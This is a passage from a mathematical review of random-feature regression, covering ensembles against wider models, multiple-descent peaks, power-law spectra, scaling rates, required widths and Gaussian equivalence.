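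Unequal eigenvalues still lead to a single ridge. In the proof, the average fit to pattern j is the expectation of sⱼgⱼ/(1 + sⱼgⱼ), where gⱼ is a random number that depends on the features and the other patterns. In a large model all the gⱼ are close to the same number, 1/μ̃, so the average fit is close to sⱼ/(μ̃ + sⱼ), as in ridge regression. Jacot and colleagues also prove that μ̃ falls towards μ as the width grows. Above the threshold, μ̃ is at most μN/(N − n), which is 2μ when N = 2n.

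The same equation explains the peak. Jacot and colleagues show that the variance from the first layer grows with the rate at which μ̃ changes with μ. A modest ridge removes most of the peak because it lowers this rate. With all eigenvalues equal to 1 and N = n, the rate falls from about 50 at μ = 0.0001 to about 2 at μ = 0.1.

For ReLU features, the effective ridge adds to the penalty already built into the kernel. In the example with n = 3d, the total is 0.36d when N ≥ n, 1.04d at N = n/2 and 3.1d at N = n/4. d'Ascoli and colleagues call the extra ridge detrimental, but this depends on the noise:

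- With noise variance 0.25, the best total ridge is 0.25d. The error of an unlimited average rises from 0.11 at N ≥ n to 0.34 at N = n/4.
- With noise variance 5, the best total ridge is 5d. An unlimited average at N = n/4 has an error of 0.69, compared with 1.64 for the unpenalised kernel limit and 0.65 with the best penalty.

### One large model or several small ones

K models of width N have KN features in total, so the natural comparison is with a single model of width KN. For Gaussian features and no ridge, the results of Jacot and colleagues imply that the first-layer variance at any input is proportional to 1/(N − n − 1) when N > n + 1. Averaging K models reduces this factor to 1/(K(N − n − 1)), while widening one model reduces it to 1/(KN − n − 1), which is always smaller. This is because each small model uses n degrees of freedom to fit the labels, for a total of Kn, while the large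 model uses only n. When N is much larger than n, both expressions are close to 1/(KN).

The table makes the comparison for the ReLU example with noise variance 0.25 and no penalty.

| N/n | One model of width N | Average of two models of width N | One model of width 2N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.52 | infinite |
| 0.9 | 3.88 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 1.1 | 4.06 | 2.08 | 0.44 |
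| 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.152 | 0.130 | 0.129 |

Averaging two small models outperforms a single model of twice the width when doubling the width brings the single model closer to the interpolation threshold. d'Ascoli and colleagues found the same exception when they varied the number of training examples.

Tuning the ridge removes the exception. In *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024) prove that if one divides a fixed number of features equally among K models and uses the best ridge for each K, the test error rises with K. Their proof compares models whose ridges give the same bias, and shows that widening a model reduces the variance faster than adding models does. The proof uses an error formula that relies on Gaussian equivalence.

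Splitting features among several models can increase the error very little. Ruben and colleagues divided 1,024 ReLU features among K models on a two-class version of CIFAR10. The error always rose with K, but only slightly until the width of each model fell to about n. Averages also performed nearly optimally over a wider range of ridges, which helps when tuning is difficult. They are also faster to fit, since inverting K matrices of size N takes about 1/K² of the time needed to invert one of size KN.

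Splitting the features among several models raises the error more when each model has far fewer features than examples, because averaging cannot remove the bias of narrow models. Ruben and colleagues applied their theory to kernel eigenvalues measured on MNIST and predicted that the error falls like M^(−0.41) in the total number of features M if the number of models stays fixed. They predict half that exponent if the width of each model grows only like √M and the number of models grows with it.

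Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, avoid the Gaussian assumption. They state that, above the threshold and without a ridge, the average of infinitely many models equals the kernel limit for a broad class of features. This cannot be true for every feature in that class at small widths. Suppose the only training input is x = 1, with label 1, and the features are e^(wx), with w equally likely to be 1 or −1. With two features, the average prediction at x = −1 is 2.01, but the kernel limit gives 0.27. With 20 features the average is about 0.28, so the equality is a good approximation at moderate width. In an experiment with six training points, Dern and colleagues could see no difference between the average of 10,000 ReLU models and the kernel limit.

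They also conclude that, above the threshold in the random-feature model, the disagreement between independently trained networks measures how much the prediction would be expected to change if the model became infinitely wide. Engineers often use this disagreement to estimate how uncertain a prediction is, but it need not indicate how much is still to be learned from more data.

### Averages of trained networks

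d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged 20 five-layer networks trained on a two-class version of CIFAR10, with each image reduced to ten numbers. They controlled how far the weights moved by rescaling the network's output. When the weights barely moved, the error of the average was roughly flat beyond the threshold, as in the random-feature model. When the weights moved more, the average did best near the threshold and then became worse with width. d'Ascoli and colleagues suggest that feature learning may explain the difference.

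Other trained networks behave more like random features. Dern and colleagues trained ReLU networks on 12,000 examples of California house prices. The average of many narrow networks differed substantially from a single very wide network. The difference was much smaller when the averaged networks were wide, although the change was less sharp than for random features. Dern and colleagues also cite experiments by Abe and colleagues on image classifiers, in which the averaged predictions of four networks correlated strongly with those of one network four times as wide.

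Language models are a counterexample. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that, once models are large enough, averaging several of them works better than training a single model with the same total number of parameters. For instance, two models of 300 million parameters beat one of 600 million. An average of three models also beat the estimated limit for a single model of unlimited size. The paper cites Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation that the data contain several useful features and each network tends to learn only one. A random-feature model cannot specialise in this way because its first layer is fixed. Ruben and colleagues therefore argue that exceptions to their theorem in deep networks must come from either poor regularisation or feature learning.

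*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) derives a similar advantage from assumed scaling laws. An ensemble with more members eventually beats one with fewer members and the same total parameters and training compute, provided the disagreement between models shrinks more slowly with model size than the size-dependent part of their loss. In unpenalised random-feature models above the threshold, the disagreement accounts for all of the excess error over the kernel limit, so the two shrink at the same rate.

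### More than one peak

The error can also peak below N = n if the training data come from groups with very different scales. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data*, from October 2026, shows this with linear random features, f(x) = a·Wx, where W is the random first layer. The labels are noiseless and follow the same linear rule in every group. The input dimension d exceeds n, so the model can still fit any labels once N reaches n.

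Suppose n₁ examples have inputs of ordinary size, and the other n₂ have inputs whose variances are smaller by a factor ε. If all input coordinates have equal variance within each group and the target has power 1 in the large-scale group, the unpenalised error on that group for very small ε is approximately

- (1 − N/d)·n₁/(n₁ − N) for N < n₁,
- (1 − N/d)·n₂N/((N − n₁)(n − N)) for n₁ < N < n, and
- (1 − n/d)·N/(N − n) for N > n.

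The error peaks at both N = n₁ and N = n. At N = n₁ the model has just enough features to fit the large-scale group exactly. The small-scale examples have little influence on the fit and act much like a weak ridge, so the peak at n₁ is finite, with a height proportional to 1/√ε. For n₁ = n₂ = 500, d = 2,000 and ε = 0.0001, the error is about 37 at N = 500. It then falls to about 3.7 near N = 730, diverges at N = 1,000 and falls to 1.0 at N = 2,000. The error does not fall before the first peak if the variances are equal, but it does if they decline as 1/j.

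With more groups at well-separated scales, there is a peak each time N reaches the running total of the group sizes, added from the largest scale to the smallest. In a simulation with groups of 50, 100, 200 and 250 examples, the peaks were at 50, 150, 350 and 600. The extra peak also appeared with MNIST and CIFAR10 images, but under artificial conditions. The labels came from a random linear rule, the ridge was only 10⁻¹², and one group's pixel values were about 30 times smaller than the other's for MNIST and 300 times smaller for CIFAR10. A second set of experiments produced the extra peak without rescaling, using groups whose variances declined at different rates.

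The paper warns that such peaks could widen the gap in error between population groups. In the rescaled example, the error on the large-scale group is 1/ε times that on the other group. But its label variance is also 1/ε times as large, so the two groups have the same error relative to label variance.

Averaging over first layers would remove the extra peaks too. For a fixed training set, the average of many unpenalised linear models recovers a fraction of the true weights, between 0 and 1, along each principal direction of the training inputs. In the equal-variance example, the averaged model's error on the large-scale group therefore never exceeds 1, the error of always predicting zero.

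## Kernels with power-law spectra

In the sphere model, the kernel has very few distinct eigenvalues. All d linear patterns share one eigenvalue, and the nonlinear patterns are too weak to learn. The eigenvalues of kernels on real data usually decline gradually, often roughly as a power of their rank. Simon and colleagues give a test-error formula that holds for any list of eigenvalues. One can use it to calculate how fast the error falls as the width or the dataset grows, and how many features are enough for a given amount of data.

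### From eigenvalues to test error

Every random feature is a mixture of the same patterns φ₁, φ₂, …, which are functions of the input:

σ(w·x) = Σᵢ √λᵢ ζᵢ(w) φᵢ(x).

Over random inputs, the patterns φᵢ(x) are uncorrelated and have mean square 1. The same holds for the coefficients ζᵢ(w) over random first-layer vectors. Averaging the product of a feature's values at x and x′ over w gives the kernel K(x, x′) = Σᵢ λᵢφᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′), so the λᵢ are its eigenvalues. These eigenvalues are defined over the whole input distribution. The n-by-n kernel matrix on the training inputs has eigenvalues near nλᵢ for the strongest patterns. The target is f\* = Σᵢ vᵢφᵢ, so vᵢ² is its power in pattern i. We write μ for λ/N, as before, to distinguish the ridge penalty from the eigenvalues.

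Averaged over datasets and first layers, the model learns a share

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ)

of pattern i. It learns strong patterns almost completely, weak ones hardly at all, and a pattern with λᵢ = γ by half. Two equations determine γ. With S₁ = ΣLᵢ, they are

κ = μ/n + κS₁/n and γ = κ + γS₁/N.

Finite data raise the ridge from μ/n to κ in the first equation, and finite width raises it again, from κ to γ, in the second. The second equation has the same form as Jacot and colleagues' equation for the effective ridge. Rearranging the two gives S₁ = n − μ/κ and S₁ = N(1 − κ/γ), so the shares add up to at most the smaller of n and N. Simon and colleagues describe this as a fixed budget that the kernel divides among the patterns. The limit arises because fitting projects the target onto the span of N features and then onto n examples, and the combined projection has rank min(N, n).

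The test error also needs S₂ = ΣLᵢ² and two measures of the signal that the model misses,

U = Σ(1 − Lᵢ)vᵢ² = Σγvᵢ²/(λᵢ + γ) and A = Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ².

After some rearrangement, the formula is

test error = [A + h(U − A) + τ²] / [1 − (S₂ + h(S₁ − S₂))/n], where h = (S₁ − S₂)/(N − S₂).

This is the error against a noisy label. The number h lies between 0 and 1 and measures the effect of finite width. In the kernel limit h is zero, and the error reduces to (A + τ²)/(1 − S₂/n), which several groups had already derived for kernel ridge regression.

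Simon and colleagues applied that known result to the random kernel K̂. They then averaged over first layers, using a standard result on large Gaussian matrices to replace the random eigenvalues with the λᵢ and the threshold κ with γ.

### The error without a penalty

Now let μ shrink to zero. If N is less than n, κ also goes to zero and the second equation gives S₁ = N. Then h = 1, and the formula becomes

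test error = n/(n − N) · (U + τ²).

As in the sphere model, the signal U that the features cannot represent acts as extra label noise.

If N is greater than n, κ stays positive and the first equation gives S₁ = n. Two substitutions simplify the result. The numerator equals (1 − h)(A + τ²) + h(U + τ²), and the denominator equals (1 − h)(n − S₂)/n. Since h/(1 − h) = (n − S₂)/(N − n), dividing gives

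test error = n/(n − S₂) · (A + τ²) + n/(N − n) · (U + τ²).

The first term is the error of the kernel limit, and the second is the error added by finite width. The condition S₁ = n doesn't involve N, so γ and U don't change with width beyond the threshold, and the second term depends on N only through the factor n/(N − n).

The sphere model provides a check. With n = 3d, each of its d linear patterns has the same unlearned share, 0.145, so a linear target of power 1 gives U = 0.145. At N = 2n the factor n/(N − n) is 1, so this is also the width penalty found earlier for that width without noise. (The appendix of the paper also has a set of equations specialised to the sphere, but they misplace the contribution of the nonlinear patterns, so the general ones are safer.)

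The effect of width therefore depends on the size of U relative to the kernel limit's error. Suppose λᵢ = i⁻² and vᵢ² = i⁻³, with 1,000 examples and no noise. Then U is about seven times the kernel limit's error, so a model with 2,000 features has eight times the limit's error. Without a penalty, it takes about 71,000 features to come within 10% of the limit's error.

### What the formula assumes

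The derivation treats the values φᵢ(x) and ζᵢ(w) as independent Gaussian numbers. This is a form of Gaussian equivalence, and Simon and colleagues support it with experiments. They fitted random ReLU features to 256 CIFAR10 images, relabelled by whether they show something one can ride, and the measured training and test errors closely matched the formula. They computed the formula's eigenvalues from the kernel matrix of 30,000 images. However, *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) studies random features for which the equivalence fails when the sizes of the model and the dataset grow with the square of the input dimension.

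*Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) proves the formula under weaker conditions. The theorem holds at finite n and N and does not involve the input dimension. With probability at least 1 − n^(−D) − N^(−D), for any chosen D, the error against the target differs from the formula by at most a small fraction of the formula's value, so the bound remains useful when the error is tiny. For typical spectra and a fixed positive ridge, that fraction is of order 1/√n + 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors.

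The main assumption is that, for any fixed weighted sum of products of the terms √λᵢφᵢ(x), the probability of straying from the mean by t times the sum's natural scale falls exponentially in t. The same must hold for the terms √λᵢζᵢ(w). Independent coordinates with light tails satisfy this assumption, but Defilippis and colleagues acknowledge that many nonlinear features do not. They expect that a longer proof would cover inputs on a sphere. The formula was still accurate in simulations with 300 clothing images from FashionMNIST.

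The theorem also requires a ridge that isn't too small, a mild condition on the weakest eigenvalues, and bounds on two ratios, S₁/S₂ and U/A. The paper's main text says that the power laws below satisfy the bound on U/A, but the calculation in its appendix shows U/A growing without limit as γ shrinks if the target is smooth enough (r above 1/2, in the notation of the next paragraphs). For such targets, the rates follow from the formula, but the proof that the formula describes the actual error is less complete.

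### How fast the error falls

Suppose that λᵢ = i^(−α) and vᵢ² = i^(−1−2αr), with α > 1 and r > 0. A larger α means that the kernel concentrates on fewer patterns. A larger r means that the target depends less on the patterns with small λᵢ. The sum Σvᵢ²/λᵢ is finite, and the target belongs to the kernel's function space, exactly when r > 1/2.

For these eigenvalues, S₁ is proportional to γ^(−1/α). The model learns roughly the first m = γ^(−1/α) patterns and misses the rest. With α = 2, 1,000 training examples, more than 1,000 random features and no ridge penalty, m is 637. The model then learns 98% of pattern 100, half of pattern 637 and 9% of pattern 2,000.

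With no noise and no penalty, m is proportional to the smaller of n and N, and the error falls at these rates:

| What limits the model | Smoothness r | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Data (N far above n) | below 1 | n^(−2αr) |
| Data (N far above n) | above 1 | n^(−2α) |
| Width (n far above N) | below 1/2 | N^(−2αr) |
| Width (n far above N) | above 1/2 | N^(−α) |

The exponent 2αr comes from the patterns that the model misses entirely, whose total power is of order m^(−2αr). The other exponents come from strong patterns that it learns almost completely. On each of these, a narrow model has an error of about γvᵢ²/λᵢ, while a wide model with limited data has an error of only about (γ/λᵢ)²vᵢ². For smooth targets, extra data therefore reduces the error faster than extra width does.

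The extra error from finite width can also limit a model with far more features than examples. With α = 2 and r = 3/4, the kernel limit's error falls like n⁻³ but U falls only like n⁻². The width must then grow like n² for the unpenalised model's error to fall as quickly as that of its kernel limit.

In the kernel limit without a penalty, S₂/n approaches (α − 1)/α, so fitting noisy labels exactly adds (α − 1)τ² to the error however large the dataset. With a penalty, the noise adds an amount of order τ²m/n, where m can now be chosen by adjusting the penalty. Missed signal adds about m^(−2αr). These terms balance at m = n^(1/(2αr+1)), which gives an error of order n^(−2αr/(2αr+1)) for r up to 1. No method can improve on this rate for all targets of the same smoothness.

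### How many features are enough

A model can reach the best rate with far fewer features than examples, because the penalty already limits it to about m patterns. Defilippis and colleagues show that, for r of at least 1/2, the smallest sufficient width grows like n to the power

1 − α/(2α·min(r, 1) + 1).

With α = 2, r = 1/2 and a million examples, the best rate is n^(−2/3), or an error of order 0.0001, and the required width is of order n^(1/3), or 100 features. The earlier bound in *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features* (Rudi and Rosasco, 2018) required n^(2/3), or 10,000, times a logarithmic factor. The smaller width saves computation, because the feature matrix has 100 million entries with 100 features and 10 billion with 10,000. The full kernel matrix has a trillion.

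These results describe growth rates, and the constants are large. The next table gives the formula's values for this example, with a noise variance of 1 and the best penalty at each width. Errors are measured against the target.

| Features | Test error | Relative to the kernel limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00125 | 9.8 |
| 300 | 0.00032 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.00017 | 1.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.00013 | 1.03 |
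| Kernel limit | 0.00013 | 1 |

With 100 features, the error is almost ten times that of the kernel limit. Part of the gap comes from a logarithmic factor that the stated rate omits. At exactly r = 1/2, the sum Σvᵢ²/λᵢ grows logarithmically, and so does the extra error from finite width. Matching the kernel to within a few percent at this sample size takes several thousand features, so the older figure of 10,000 is less excessive than the exponents imply.

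The two exponents differ because the proofs make different assumptions about the features. For a first-layer vector w, the sum Σλᵢζᵢ(w)²/(λᵢ + γ) measures how much its feature contributes in the directions the model can learn. The average of this sum over w is S₁, which is of order 100 here. Rudi and Rosasco assume only that the features are bounded and continuous, which limits the sum to at most a constant times 1/γ, or about 10,000. The width in their theorem grows with this bound, because a few unusual features could reach it.

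Rudi and Rosasco also prove a second result for features whose largest value is comparable to the average. Drawing the influential features more often and scaling them down can always achieve this, although doing so exactly requires knowing the input distribution. In the example, this result already gives n^(1/3). Defilippis and colleagues obtain the same exponent for every r between 1/2 and 1, and their main assumption similarly keeps the sum close to its average for nearly every w. They also show that fewer features would not be enough, at least according to the formula, and cover targets with r below 1/2. Rudi and Rosasco had no lower bound on the width, but they tested their prediction on a one-dimensional spline kernel with 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The number of features needed to come within 5% of the kernel's error agreed with the theory.

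A smoother target needs more features because the data allow a lower error, which a narrow model could not reach. With α = 2 and r = 3/4, the required width is n^(1/2), or 1,000 for a million examples. For rough targets, with r below 1/2, a model of just the right width reaches the best rate without a ridge penalty, since the small number of features limits how many patterns it can fit.

### More features and more data

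Simon and colleagues also use the formula to prove that, with the best ridge at each size, adding features or examples never raises the test error, for any eigenvalues, target and noise level. Adding either strictly lowers the error if the kernel can learn any part of the target. Mei and Montanari had seen this pattern in plots for data on the sphere.

The proof compares a model with a larger one that has the same γ. Fixing γ also fixes S₁, S₂, U and A. A larger N then makes h smaller, which lowers the numerator of the error formula and raises its denominator. A larger n also raises the denominator. One can always keep γ fixed by increasing the ridge to

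μ = γ(1 − S₁/N)(n − S₁),

so the larger model does better at this ridge, and at its own best ridge it does at least as well.

This theorem is about the formula, so it relies on the same Gaussian assumption. It applies to the average error, with the ridge tuned separately for each combination of N and n. With no ridge, the formulas above guarantee an improvement only when the larger of N and n increases.

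The result gives a reason to prefer wide models that doesn't depend on fitting the training data exactly, but the benefit can be very small. In the example with a million training points, going from 10,000 features to infinitely many lowers the error by 3%.

### When the best fit has almost no training error

The ratio of training error to test error measures how closely a model fits its training labels. In the kernel limit, the formula gives this ratio as (1 − S₁/n)². It is zero without a penalty and approaches 1 as the penalty grows. Simon and colleagues call overfitting "obligatory" when only a ratio of zero minimizes the test error.

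For power-law spectra they find exactly when this happens. Write β for 1 + 2αr, the exponent of vᵢ², and measure the noise variance τ² relative to the test error that the model would have with neither noise nor penalty. In large datasets, the best ratio is zero if and only if this relative noise is at most

(β − α)/(α(α − 1)).

The target must therefore decline at least as fast as the eigenvalues, and the noise must be small compared with the signal the model has yet to learn. With α = 2 and β = 3, the limit is 1/2. Without noise, stopping when the training error is a quarter of the test error would give a test error 2.7 times that of an exact fit.

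The case with a million examples, where a penalty was essential, has the same exponents. Without noise, the unpenalised kernel's error there would be about 2.5 × 10⁻¹², and a noise variance of 1 is far more than half of that. With any fixed amount of noise, a growing dataset eventually reaches this situation, because the unlearned signal keeps shrinking and the noise does not. Simon and colleagues therefore argue that theories with fixed noise, including the work on benign overfitting, describe a regime in which an exact fit can at best be harmless. In their own analysis, the noise shrinks along with the unlearned signal, so both remain relevant.

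Whether this is reasonable depends on the data. They tested it on three image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR10 and a collection of house numbers, using kernel regression with the tangent kernel of a very wide convolutional network. On all three, the test error was lowest when the training error was close to zero. When they added noise to the labels, the test error was lowest at a nonzero training error, as the theory predicts.

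To compare the whole curves with the theory, they needed α and β. Fitting a line to the measured eigenvalues is unreliable because only the first few are accurate. In a synthetic test with true exponents of 1.1 and 1.3, this method gave 0.90 and 1.37. They instead estimated α from how the trace of the inverse kernel matrix grows with n, and β from how the test error falls. In the same test, this gave 1.13 and 1.30. With exponents estimated this way, the theory predicted how the image kernels' test error depends on the training error, apart from an overall scale, which they fitted.

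The labels in these datasets are unusually clean, so the result supports exact fitting only for similar tasks. The result also depends on the kernel.

### Power laws in data and in trained networks

Random layers tend to preserve power laws that are already in the inputs. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, prove this for Gaussian inputs whose covariance eigenvalues fall like j^(−α) and for polynomial activations of degree p. The j-th eigenvalue of the feature covariance is then of order

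(log^(p−1)(j + 1)/j)^α

for almost all j up to N. The exponent is unchanged apart from the logarithm. For p of 2 or more, the result requires d to exceed N^(1/p) by a small power of N, so a quadratic activation can extend a power law in d dimensions to nearly d² features.

ReLU is not a polynomial, but in their experiments its leading eigenvalues declined at the same rate as those of the inputs. They also passed CIFAR10 images through deeper networks and found a spectrum close to a power law at every layer, although the exponent changed. It was 1.35 for the images and between 1.40 and 1.53 in the last layer of three trained networks. In random fully connected networks, the spectrum became flatter with each layer.

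These spectra are one possible explanation of neural scaling laws, the finding that the loss of large trained networks falls roughly as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computation used. Maloney, Roberts and Sully proposed a solvable model in which the features are random linear combinations of Gaussian inputs and the target weights all have the same variance. On average this makes vᵢ² proportional to λᵢ. Taking them as equal, with no noise or penalty, both branches of the error formula reduce to

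γ·nN/|N − n|.

The expression is symmetric in n and N because γ depends only on the smaller one. Away from the peak, the error falls as min(n, N)^(−(α − 1)). Data and width have the same exponent, so when computation is proportional to nN, the best way to use a larger budget is to increase both at the same rate.

This symmetry is a special case of the rates in the table. In that model r is (1 − 1/α)/2, which is always below 1/2, the range in which the data and width exponents agree. Defilippis and colleagues recover the model's rates as one case of their own. Their rates also match those that others had derived for stochastic gradient descent on linear features, with the ridge corresponding to an inverse step size. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) extends the analysis to a student model trained on a teacher's labels.

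The theory shows that power-law improvement can occur without feature learning. It doesn't determine the exponents of a real language model, because it takes the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients as given, and training changes both.

### Rare features

The eigenvalues may also fail to determine the exponents even when the features are fixed. Sous and Winer (2026), in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, keep the linear random features and the power-law covariance but make most input coordinates zero in most examples. Coordinate j is nonzero with probability j^(−a−1), in which case it equals ±j^(−(b+1)/2). They give the example of a rare medical term, which appears in few documents but is highly informative when it does. The labels are a noiseless linear function of the inputs, and the model fits them exactly whenever it can.

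For a > 0 the test error is of order

N^(−(a+b+1)) + n^(−(a+b+1)/(a+1)).

The width exponent matches that of a Gaussian model with the same covariance. The data exponent is smaller by a factor of a + 1, because coordinate j appears about n·j^(−a−1) times in n examples. Coordinates beyond about n^(1/(a+1)) probably never appear, so the model cannot learn their weights. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, the exponents are 2.3 for width and 1.15 for data. The eigenvalue formula would predict 2.3 for both, so the Gaussian assumption gives the wrong data exponent here.

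Sparsity also moves the double-descent peak. For a = 1, the expected number of coordinates that appear at least once is about 1.77√n, or 177 for 10,000 examples. The training inputs span at most that many dimensions, and the noiseless linear labels lie in the same span. A model with about 177 features can therefore fit all the labels, and the error peaks near this width instead of at N = n.

The number of examples should then grow faster than the width as the compute budget increases. Sous and Winer take the compute needed to train to completion as N·n·min(N, n). For a = 1, the best width grows like the fourth root of the budget and the best number of examples like its square root, so doubling the width requires four times as much data. With dense inputs and the same compute formula, the two would grow at the same rate.

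In an experiment with frozen ReLU features, the asymmetry was smaller but still present. On sparse inputs, the exponent was about 1.5 for width and about 1.2 for data. On dense inputs, it was about 1.5 for both. The theory does not cover label noise or a ridge penalty, and Sous and Winer expect noise to stop the error from falling below some level. In the Gaussian theory, the error falls faster with data than with width when the target is smooth. Rare features have the opposite effect, so explaining a measured gap between the two exponents requires some knowledge of the data.

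## Samples and features that grow with the square of the dimension

As N and n grow, the error falls smoothly when the spectrum follows a power law, but in steps on a high-dimensional sphere, where large groups of patterns share an eigenvalue. Mei and Montanari solved the linear step, where N and n are of order d. A random-feature model learns the quadratic part of the target when both are of order d², the cubic part when both are of order d³, and so on.

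### The staircase

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues proved this in two extreme cases in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019). With unlimited data and N well between d^k and d^(k+1), the best random-feature fit has the same limiting error as polynomial regression of degree k on the raw inputs. With unlimited width and n in that range, kernel ridge regression also has this error, and no method whose kernel depends only on x·x′ can do better. Both results hold for any fixed target. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari later showed that when N and n are finite and of different orders, the smaller one determines the degree.

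The number of polynomial terms explains where the steps are. A quadratic function of d = 100 variables can have 100 squares and 4,950 products of two different variables, for a total of d(d + 1)/2 = 5,050 quadratic terms. On the sphere the squares add up to a constant, which leaves 5,049 independent patterns, close to d²/2. The next step requires about d³/6 examples, or roughly 170,000.

A target with a single quadratic term, such as x₁x₂, needs just as many examples. The random first-layer vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, so the kernel gives all 5,049 quadratic patterns the same eigenvalue, and the model learns the same share of each. By the eigenvalue formula, the learned shares of all patterns add up to at most n. With 500 examples, the model therefore learns at most 10% of each quadratic pattern and misses at least 81% of the variance of x₁x₂.

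Ghorbani and colleagues tested random features on a quadratic target in up to 100 dimensions, defined as the sum of the squares of half the coordinates minus the sum of the squares of the other half. Random features did no better than predicting a constant. For a cubic target, a sum of functions of single coordinates, they then pointed every first-layer vector along a coordinate axis and again fitted only the output weights. The error fell well below that of a constant prediction. A network with on the order of d neurons can therefore represent such targets, but only with suitable first-layer vectors. Training the first layer can find these vectors and reduce the number of examples required.

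### The exact curve at each step

Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, calculated the error at the steps themselves, where N and n are both of order d^k. The formula has the same form at every step. For the quadratic step, one can take Mei and Montanari's formula for the sphere and make three changes:

- The number of quadratic patterns, d²/2, replaces d.
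- The quadratic part of the target, with power P₂, replaces the linear part. Everything of higher degree, with power P₊, acts as noise.
- The ratio μ₂²/μ₊² replaces ζ². Here μ₂ = E[σ(G)(G² − 1)]/√2, and μ₊² is the variance of σ(G) that the best quadratic approximation leaves unexplained.

The test error is then P₂B + (P₊ + τ²)V + P₊. The model learns the constant and linear parts completely, so they add nothing to the limiting error.

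For the ReLU, μ₂² is 1/(4π), or about 0.080, and μ₊² is about 0.011, so the new ratio is 7.06, compared with 2.75 at the linear step. This ratio is also the critical signal-to-noise ratio for a wide model, so fitting the labels exactly is best at the quadratic step only if the data are cleaner than the linear step requires. The built-in ridge is weaker at the quadratic step because the quadratic terms have moved from the noise to the signal.

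The table gives the limiting error of a very wide ReLU model with no penalty, for a quadratic target of power 1.

| n divided by d²/2 | Examples if d = 100 | Error, no noise | Error, τ² = 0.25 | Error, τ² = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 2.95 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 4.68 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 3.27 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 0.54 |

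The steps are not sharp in 100 dimensions. The linear plateau should extend from 100 to 5,000 examples, but the model has already learned a good part of the quadratic target from 2,500 examples.

With strong noise, the error peaks near n = d²/2. This peak remains finite and appears even at infinite width. Hu and colleagues attribute it to the equal eigenvalues, which make the model start fitting all the quadratic patterns at once. A separate peak occurs at N = n at every step and grows without bound as the penalty shrinks.

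Near this peak, a narrower model can have lower error than a wide one. At τ² = 5 and n = d²/2, the wide model's error is 4.68. A model whose width is much larger than d but much smaller than d² cannot represent the quadratic part, so its limiting error is 1. A well-tuned ridge penalty removes the peaks, as it does at the linear step, so a narrower model is no longer needed to avoid them.

Generalised cross-validation estimates the test error from the training data alone, so one can use it to tune the penalty λ without knowing the target. The estimate is the training error divided by the square of (λ/n)·tr[(ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹], and Hu and colleagues show that it converges to the error on new noisy labels.

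The theorem has three main restrictions. The penalty must stay positive as the sizes grow, as in Mei and Montanari's result. The target's coefficients at the current step and above must be random, although Hu and colleagues conjecture that any fixed target gives the same curve. The activation must contain a component of every degree up to the current step. The ReLU meets this condition at the quadratic step but not at the cubic one, because max(u, 0) = u/2 + |u|/2 has no odd part beyond the linear term. Shifting the ReLU sideways adds the missing terms. In simulations with 50 dimensions and polynomial activations, the measured errors closely followed the predicted curves.

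### Gaussian equivalence in general

The same curves describe a simpler model with Gaussian features. This is a case of Gaussian equivalence, which in general means that the training and test errors keep the same limits when we replace each example's pair (f\*(x), φ(x)) of target and feature vector with a Gaussian vector that has the same mean and covariance.

For random features, one can make the replacement degree by degree. Every feature is a sum

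σ(w·x) = μ₀ + μ₁H₁(w·x) + μ₂H₂(w·x) + …,

where H₁(u) = u, H₂(u) = (u² − 1)/√2, and the later H's are polynomials of increasing degree. For Gaussian u, they all have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. Each H_k(w·x) is in turn a weighted sum of uncorrelated degree-k polynomials in the coordinates of x. The Gaussian model substitutes an independent Gaussian number for each of these polynomials.

When N and n are of order d, all terms above the linear one act as independent noise, which gives the linear-plus-noise replacement used for the sphere. When N and n are of order d², the quadratic terms must also be kept, and only terms of degree 3 and higher act as noise.

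It is not obvious that this should work, because the quadratic terms are uncorrelated but far from independent. In 50 dimensions there are 1,275 of them, all functions of the same 50 numbers.

The early results concerned the eigenvalues of the feature matrix. Pennington and Worah (2017) showed that, for Gaussian inputs and weights, the limiting eigenvalues depend on the activation only through a few Gaussian averages, as *Widely Linear Gaussian Equivalence for Complex Random Features* (2026) recounts. Gerace and colleagues (2020) then used the replica method to calculate the errors of random-feature models for a range of losses, including classification losses.

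Proofs for N and n of order d followed. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) summarises three of them:

- Goldt and colleagues (2022) proved conditions for the equivalence when a single-layer generative model produces the data. They also applied the Gaussian description to features learned beforehand.
- Hu and Lu (2023) proved that nonlinear random features and Gaussian features with the same covariance have the same limiting training and test errors. Their result covers convex losses with a ridge penalty.
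- Montanari and Saeed (2022) proved that the training error depends only on the mean and covariance for a broader class of features. For test error, they proved this for the smallest value among all models that nearly minimise the training error.

Montanari and Saeed's proof relies on an assumption that effectively requires the trained model's output on a new input to be close to Gaussian, as Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*.

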